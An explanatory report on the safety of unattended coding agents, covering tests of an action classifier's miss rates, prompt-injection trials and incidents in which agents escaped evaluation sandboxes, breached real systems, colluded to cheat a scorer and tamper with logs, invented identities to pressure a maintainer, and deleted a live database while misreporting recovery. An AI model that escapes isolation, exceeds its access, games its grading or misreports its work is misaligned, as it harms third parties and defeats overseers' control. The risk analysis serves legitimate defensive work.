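Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

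These sessions involved real work, unlike those in the tester study, but the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rate of severe harm across all sessions would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode. Auto mode would then have the higher rate, the reverse of the order among flagged sessions. These flagging rates are invented. Anthropic does not publish the real ones, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual rates of harm across all sessions.

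Users also chose their own approval mode. Someone who works on a live database may keep manual approval because the work is dangerous, and those sessions would contain more severe harm under any system. The comparison is therefore consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't prove it. Anthropic designed, paid for and published both this analysis and the tester study as part of its case for changing the default.

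### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

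The results on unseen attacks are the most convincing because they suggest that the improvement was general. The 7% is a little optimistic, since it includes the attacks that Anthropic used to make the changes. Anthropic also warns against reading it as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic calls the work a pilot and does not say who paid for it.

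Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well auto mode resists prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times against each model, for 720 attempts per model. In auto mode, none of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in the test.

This perfect score is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. When Trajectory Labs ran the Claude models with approvals turned off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, which would be two out of 2,160. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, are better evidence of what an automatic reviewer can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's reviewer, a reduction of about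 two thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

Even with zero successes in 720 independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are not really independent. If each set of ten counts as one attempt, the test has only 72 attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. An attacker who writes new attacks against the current models might succeed even more often.

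### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorised actions in their test, a far higher share than in any of Anthropic's own tests. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 instructions for four routine operations tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The instructions varied in how precisely they described the task, how many items they could apply to, and how serious a mistake would be. For each instruction, the researchers defined in advance exactly what the user had authorised, then placed very similar items beside the authorised ones, such as another user's job with almost the same name.

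Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the instructions in auto mode, in isolated containers with simulated systems. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Type of action | Unauthorised | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
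| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Some of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the file edits. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder because developers can undo changes to code. In this test, the folder also held files that recorded the state of running systems, so an edit had effects well beyond the code. One job, removing stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would have been 64%. The nightly agent's owner can respond by keeping any file that controls a live system out of the agent's working folder.

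Chance alone can't explain the rest of the difference. Even for the actions that the classifier judged, the 70% miss rate is far above 30%, the top of the interval for Anthropic's result. The two tests used very different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases arose by accident in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues designed every scenario to test the boundary of what the user had authorised. Their test therefore consisted almost entirely of the kind of case that Anthropic had identified as the classifier's weakness. The classifier also had no access to the tool results that would have shown who owned what.

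Ji and colleagues describe their work as a stress test and say that their figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions in the test, but this is not an estimate of its miss rate in normal use. The scenarios were still plausible, since Anthropic's own examples of what the classifier should block include a vague request to clean up old branches and a request to cancel "my job". In the test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions on branches and 17 of 32 on computing jobs.

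Auto mode brought little overall benefit on these tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely, compared with 29.7% with no approval, and auto mode also blocked about a fifth of the authorised actions. The study covered only one model and ran each instruction once. Another Claude model decided which actions were unauthorised, although a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases, and reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so neither the 17% nor the 81% was measured on the current version.

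Running the model for the whole test cost about $16, so a company could afford a similar test of its own agent's instructions, although writing the scenarios would take much more of its time. The result would be more relevant to its agent than either published figure.

### Judging what a command does

A classifier that reads only the text of a command can also miss the command's effects, which can differ between projects because the command may start other code that the classifier has not seen. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated container and keeps a saved copy of the earlier state. A second model then reads a short report of what the command did and decides whether to keep the result or return to the saved state.

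Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks that could lead to harm if an agent did as it was asked. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but they ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result does not measure Anthropic's own product.

Caper combines judgement with rollback. Rollback can restore a deleted file but cannot recall data that has left the container, so Wu and colleagues impose a hard block on outgoing network access while the command runs.

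### Whether removing the human raises the risk

Whether a classifier is safer than a human reviewer depends on how carefully the person reviews. A classifier is probably safer than someone who approves prompts out of habit. The testers in Anthropic's study missed more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start of a session, and they caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed. The selection of flagged sessions weakens the comparison between the testers and the classifier, but it still favors the classifier.

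The evidence supports replacing habitual approval with a classifier, but it is little help in judging whether a classifier could replace careful review. None of the August tests measured reviewers who had time, expertise and a stake in the outcome. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

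A person in an interactive auto mode session can still interrupt the agent, clarify an instruction or notice that something looks odd. Unattended runs lose these opportunities as well as human approval. The tester study measured only whether people block a dangerous command when they see it, and Anthropic gives no separate results for headless runs.

IMDA's OpenClaw case study gives more cautious advice about these runs. It advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially one that can execute commands or use accounts. For organisations that do this anyway, it recommends arranging oversight, monitoring or a time limit. OpenClaw is a particularly risky product. It began as a hobby project, and by late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities in it, over ten of them critical. IMDA still considers many of the underlying principles, including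 meaningful human oversight and continuous monitoring, broadly applicable to other autonomous agents. The nightly agent can execute commands, so its owner should take the advice seriously. A fixed finishing time and an alert to an engineer on call would meet much of it without anyone having to watch all night.

IMDA and Anthropic agree that human approval should be reserved for the most important decisions. IMDA lists financial transactions, running code in live systems, deleting critical data and sending messages on the organisation's behalf. It wants the system to enforce the approval, because an agent can lose track of a written instruction to ask first. If no approver is available, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. An unattended agent would then leave such actions until someone could approve them. This slows the work, but people will probably read three requests a day more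 carefully than three hundred.

The engineers' morning review of the nightly agent is an approval of this kind, but it cannot stop a harmful command during the night. The company depends on its hard limits and the classifier to do that.

The company also has to decide what happens when the classifier keeps blocking the agent. Repeated blocks may be false alarms, or the agent may be confused or under an attacker's influence. In March, Anthropic wrote that a headless run ended after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Under the newer behaviour set out in the table of approval rules, the agent keeps working. This lets a useful run survive a false alarm, but it also gives a misdirected agent more attempts, each of which the classifier might misjudge. The company therefore adds its own limit, which ends a run after three blocks in a row and alerts the engineer on call. A limit of twenty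 blocks in total would have no effect, because each run has only about five actions.

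## What incidents show about controls that failed

The published miss rates come from tests in which people were looking for failures. Incidents show how controls fail when nobody expects it, and how long it takes anyone to notice. Most of the well-documented cases happened in 2026 at AI developers or their testing partners, but an earlier one involved an ordinary product.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the system back.

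Only a written instruction had protected the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the platform would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, which is a hard limit. Lemkin was working with the agent himself, so this was not a fully unattended run, but his presence helped only with the recovery. The agent's false statement also shows why incident investigators should rely on logs and backups instead of the agent's own account.

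### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. They ran on isolated machines with no direct internet connection. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of what followed.

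The machines needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched packages from outside. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses in this service and exploited them to reach the internet. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

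The isolation had failed weeks earlier. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet through the same service, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

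Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Monitoring worked at least twice before the breach, but the response was too weak. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the communication between the agents was. An alert therefore reduces risk only if the person who receives it can recognise a serious problem and has the authority to stop the agent.

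Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about other suspicious activity led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials.

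OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate isolated environments used an unauthorised shared channel. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then worked together for days to make the automatic scorer accept the cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

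The investigation supports OpenAI's account of the breach itself, but it covered only 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. Fortune (2026) adds that the scope excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's report. That account is unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little reason to doubt what the company admits, but it may be incomplete.

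The nightly agent gets its libraries from an approved package service. If that service runs on the company's internal network, a weakness in its software could give the agent a route to systems that the agent's own credential does not open. The company should put the service in its own isolated network and look for unexpected connections from it.

### One testing company behind several breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude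 in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environment, knew this.

In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, Claude could not reach its fictional target and broke into an unrelated company's application instead.

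Isolation failed, and nobody had checked that it was in place. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet connection beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. IMDA's check, in which the agent attempts a forbidden action, would probably have exposed an open connection in minutes. The same check would not have protected OpenAI for long, because OpenAI's machines had no direct connection and its agents got out by exploiting unknown weaknesses. An organisation therefore has to test isolation before the first run and keep watching for traffic that should not exist.

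The models' own judgement was not a reliable safeguard either. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

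Irregular was also testing models for other developers. On 29 July it told OpenAI about a similar incident, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. An OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. According to EDRM (2026), Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at another company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered that company's internal systems. Semafor identifies Irregular as the testing company in the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI cases.

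CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular said it had made internet access available "unintentionally" and blamed "human oversight" for giving a fictional target the same name as a real company. Irregular normally checks for such matches. It also plans to improve log monitoring, because the tests generate so much traffic. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems, but its customers are the AI developers, not the organisations that the models attacked. A professor quoted by The Record called this statement "probably true as intended" but potentially misleading because of where Irregular placed it.

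The three developers have different models and staff, but mistakes at one supplier exposed all of them. Counting these as three independent failures of isolation would misjudge the risk, which matters when combining the failure rates of several controls. The nightly agent's owner may have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it buys the agent's model and the action classifier from one supplier, a single fault could affect both, so the risk register should name each control's supplier.

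### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, not to take part in a hacking exercise. On 18 June 2026, the agent used an Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent bypassed the restrictions and reached non-public files.

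The controls on both the portal and the agent were inadequate. The portal was an old system with a weakness in its public interface, and the agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's products. The harm appears to have been small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the Australian government called the impact "relatively minor".

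The delay was more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of old runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing the agency's public address for reporting security problems. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, almost 13 weeks after the agent had used it.

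The November documents also cast doubt on an earlier assurance. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contacts with other government websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal.

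The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach and the delay. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before informing anyone, but had learned to give notice even with partial information. He also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but it is a single case and Kwon's own account.

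### Why 8% is not a deployment rate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

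In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. Anthropic's tester study left out careful reviewers like this maintainer.

AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' safety classifiers, so no technical control failed in the way that OpenAI's isolation did. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and the prompt did not specify how agents could use the internet. AISI says the risk was acceptable with earlier models, but that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

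The 8% also depends on which models AISI ran most often.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the overall share might have been 21%, and without Mythos 5 it would have been about 1%. The runs were not independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A confidence interval like the one for Anthropic's classifier would therefore be too narrow.

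The unusual test conditions are the main reason not to apply the figure elsewhere. AISI had instructed the agents to attack computer systems, so they were already looking for weaknesses. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds. An agent that updates software libraries has a different task and normally works with its safeguards on. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

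A comparison with Anthropic's review shows how much the conditions matter. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Over the nightly agent's 10,000 runs a year, AISI's rate would mean about 820 runs with unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic's would mean one run with unauthorised access every two or three years. Neither figure is an estimate for the nightly agent, but AISI's runs show that agents can take unsanctioned actions without being asked to, which is enough to put the risk on the register.

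### How long the breaches went unnoticed

The organisations that ran the agents took between three days and about three months to discover what had happened.

| Incident in 2026 | Breach or unsanctioned activity began | Operator discovered it | Delay | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Monitoring of network traffic |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Investigation of an alert about other activity |
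| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 8 weeks | Review of old runs |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest case | Review of old runs |

Detection therefore often took weeks, but not always. AISI, the only operator whose monitoring caught the activity directly, had the shortest delay in the table. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, even though it had not designed the monitoring for this purpose. The nine days listed for Hugging Face understate OpenAI's delay, because OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet through the package service eight weeks before the company recognized the connection.

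The Hugging Face attack ended both of the longer delays. It led OpenAI to review its old runs, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to do the same. They could find the earlier breaches only because they had kept the records. The nightly agent's owner should keep its logs for at least as long as the slowest of these discoveries took.

Outsiders noticed first in some cases, but the pattern is weaker than the Hugging Face attack suggests. Another example is DseWiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts. The wiki's moderators began to delete the pages in June, and outside researchers made the episode public in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Fortune reports that the agents' activity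 had stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that the company already knew. If they are right, OpenAI had detected the problem but not disclosed it.

In other cases, the victims did not notice the intrusion. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. An organisation that runs agents cannot rely on the people it harms to report the harm, so it has to look for it itself.

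### Tasks that the agents could not complete

Several of these agents went beyond what they were allowed to do after something blocked their task. The portal had refused the Medicare agent. In the earliest episode in OpenAI's report, on 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into the package service.

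OpenAI's figures from ExploitGym support the connection. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have not been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task came up there more than 40 times as often as a solved one. Agents also joined the message board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Hard tasks take longer, so it is difficult to separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of having more time.

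AISI found that its agents sometimes acted without permission even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain such actions. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some models for probing their environment, because probing had let them finish tasks that were not working as intended.

An ordinary agent will also meet blocked tasks. The nightly agent might have to repair a test that depends on a deleted file, or update a library that is no longer available. Its instructions should say that an unfinished repair is acceptable. The company should also set a time limit on each run, since the agent might not follow that instruction. Repeated failures on the same library are a useful warning, and an engineer can look at them before the next night's run.

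### What the published cases leave out

All the incidents except Replit's involved internal models or evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the protections in their products would have made a great difference. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that Codex's software and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These claims are plausible, but each company made them after the event and about its own products. A flag helps only if something then stops the agent, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June.

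Ordinary companies rarely publish such failures. The Replit case is known because an angry customer described it in public. A company that restores a deleted database from a backup has little reason to mention it. The published cases also come disproportionately from organisations that searched their records. A developer that has reported no incidents may have safer agents, or may not have looked for incidents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

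The number of uneventful runs is usually unknown as well. OpenAI has examined billions of runs and notified more than 100 organisations, but dividing one number by the other would not give a rate of harm, because many runs may have affected the same organisation and the review, which goes back to November 2025, is still under way. Even Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 includes only the cases its search found. The nightly agent's owner can use these incidents to decide which failures belong in its register and which controls to test, but it will have to estimate how often those failures occur from its own runs.

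## Calculating the risk that remains

An unattended agent does harm when it attempts something dangerous and none of its controls stops it. An organisation can estimate how often that will happen by multiplying the number of dangerous attempts by the share that gets past each control. The inputs are uncertain, and two controls may fail on the same actions, which would make the estimate too low.

### The formula

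For an agent with an action classifier and isolation, the formula is:

harmful events a year = runs a year × chance of a dangerous attempt per run × share of attempts the classifier misses × share of those misses that isolation does not stop

A dangerous attempt is an action that would cause harm if no control stopped it. The nightly agent does 10,000 runs a year, and the company assumes one dangerous attempt per 1,000 runs, or ten a year. It uses the classifier's 17% miss rate from Anthropic's test on real overeager actions, so 1.7 attempts a year get past the classifier. It also assumes that isolation fails to stop 20% of those, which leaves 0.34 harmful events a year, or about one every three years. These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones for this agent.

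A manager will probably also want to know the chance of at least one harmful event in a year. Suppose that every run has the same small chance p of causing one, and that runs do not affect each other. The chance that N runs all pass without harm is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−Np) when p is small. Np is the expected number of events, so:

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−expected events)

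For 0.34 expected events, this is 29%. It is a little below 34% because some years would have more than one event.

| Illustrative assumptions | Attempts past the classifier | Harmful events a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses 17%, isolation fails on 20% of those | 1.7 | 0.34 | 29% |
| Classifier misses 17%, isolation fails on 50% of those | 1.7 | 0.85 | 57% |
| Classifier misses 30%, isolation fails on 50% of those | 3.0 | 1.5 | 78% |

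The 30% in the last row is roughly the upper bound of the 95% interval for Anthropic's 52 actions, so it is not an extreme assumption. Changing two uncertain inputs is enough to make a harmful event likely, rather than unlikely, in any one year.

The conversion to a yearly chance is wrong if runs are linked. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, and counting them as 700 independent events would make no sense. The nightly agent's runs could be linked if an attacker planted instructions on a web page that several libraries share. If harmful events always came in groups of five, 0.34 events a year would mean only 0.068 groups a year, and the chance of any harm in a year would fall to 7%, but each group would bring five harmful events at once.

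The chance of a dangerous attempt also depends on the length of the run. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models it as a small chance at each step that accumulates over the run. If the nightly agent's runs grew from five actions to ten, the chance of an attempt would roughly double. The paper's claim that it would more than double holds only if later steps are riskier than earlier ones.

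The company should repeat the calculation for each harm, because the controls are more effective against some than others. The 0.34 covers overeager actions that affect systems outside the agent's machine. For a stolen credential, the classifier's 5.7% miss rate on synthetic data leaks is a better input than 17%. Isolation doesn't keep a dangerous library out of the product, because the agent is supposed to write to the repository. The last term for that harm is therefore 100% until the company adds another control, such as the engineers' review. The company can then add up the expected events for all the harms.

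Some researchers use the term residual risk for only part of this formula. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) uses it for the share of risky runs in which the forbidden action still gets through a guardrail. An organisation must still multiply this miss rate by the number of risky runs to estimate the expected harm.

### Severity as a range

The formula counts events without regard to their size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the chance of failure by the value at risk, the scope of what the agent may change on its own, and the number of further steps before somebody catches the failure. These factors help set the low and high ends of a severity range. For the nightly agent, a harmful event that an engineer notices the next morning might cost $10,000, while one that spreads to customers might cost $1 million.

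Multiplying by 0.34 gives an expected loss of between $3,400 and $340,000 a year. The company can use this figure to compare the risk with the price of a new control, but it would rarely lose an amount like that. It would lose nothing in about seven years out of ten, and could lose $1 million or more in a bad year. It should therefore report the chance of an event and its cost range separately, as a 29% chance of losing between $10,000 and $1 million.

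### When miss rates multiply

The last term in the formula is the share of the classifier's misses that isolation does not stop. This share can differ greatly from isolation's miss rate on dangerous actions in general.

Suppose the company tests both controls on 1,000 dangerous actions. The classifier misses 170 and isolation fails to stop 200. If the failures are unrelated, isolation will fail on 20% of the classifier's misses, so 34 actions will get past both. But isolation could fail on all 170 of the classifier's misses. The company would then expect 1.7 harmful events a year instead of 0.34, with an 82% chance of at least one. Each control's own miss rate would be the same in both cases.

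The classifier and isolation will probably miss some of the same actions by the nightly agent. The classifier tends to miss actions that look authorised, and many of these will use the credential and network addresses that isolation has to allow for the agent to do its work. This could explain a result like the second row of the table, where isolation stops only half of what the classifier misses.

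*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 dangerous agent actions. One control used 174 fixed rules to search the text of each action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models acting as judges, much like an action classifier.

| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Expected to pass both if independent | Actually passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
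| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

One of the two model judges missed 59 actions, and the other missed 29 of those, or 49%. Using the second judge's overall miss rate of 10.5% would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of almost five. Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since a DeepSeek judge shared misses with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic about as much as Anthropic's own models did with each other.

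Combining different kinds of control works better. The study detected no connection between the rules and the judges, but Yang cautions that this does not establish independence, because the sample was too small to rule a connection out. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, which they were not written to cover. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, the overlap between the rules and the judges was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. The study did not cover isolation, so the company has to test it on the actions that its own classifier misses.

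The study also showed that the miss rate for unattended runs depends on how referrals are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. When nobody is there to answer, a referral stops an action only if the system denies the action by default.

### Shared causes

Two controls can also fail together because a single fault disables both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, treats this as a separate term. If q is the chance that a shared cause defeats both controls when they are needed, and m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates the rest of the time, then:

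chance that both fail = q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂

For the nightly agent, m₁ × m₂ is 0.17 × 0.20, or 3.4%. A shared cause with a 3% chance raises the total to 6.3%, which means 0.63 harmful events a year and a 47% chance of at least one. If the company then improves both controls until each misses 1%, it will still expect 0.30 events a year, almost all from the shared cause.

The classifier and the network isolation could fail together if one configuration file controls both, or if an attacker gains administrator access to the agent's machine. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends using different technologies, signal paths and power sources for protections that must not fail together. The company can do something similar by enforcing isolation outside the agent's machine, under a separate administrator account.

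Software engineers encountered the same problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's finding that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found many shared failures.

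Anthropic argues that the two layers of auto mode, a tool-result scanner and a classifier, strengthen each other against prompt injection. The argument is reasonable because the classifier never receives the planted text, which removes one obvious reason both layers might fail together. No attack in a test Anthropic commissioned succeeded with both layers running. However, the published results don't show how many attacks each layer stopped, so they can't show how much the second layer adds.

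An organisation can avoid multiplying miss rates by measuring all its controls together. *Belief at Risk* (2026) suggests comparing the number of incidents before and after introducing controls. If human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, then 20% of the risk remains, however much the controls overlap. This works for frequent, minor incidents that somebody reliably records. The nightly agent's company would have to run it without controls to get the first number. After introducing them, it would count no harmful events in most years, so the controls would appear to be perfect.

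### What zero failures can show

A count of zero still contains some information, and the rule of three is a simple way to use it. If an event has a chance p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper limit of a 95% interval for p is about 3/n. This rule works well for more than about 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no complications in their operations.

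For the same prompt injection test, the rule gives the two limits mentioned earlier. The limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%, if all 720 failed attempts count as independent trials, and 3/72, or about 4%, if only the 72 scenarios do.

The right number of trials is probably between 72 and 720. Statisticians estimate it by dividing 720 by 1 + 9r, where r is the correlation between the ten repetitions of each scenario, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.3, the test is equivalent to about 195 independent trials, and the limit is 1.5%. Nobody can calculate r from a test in which every attempt failed, so quoting the 4% limit is safer.

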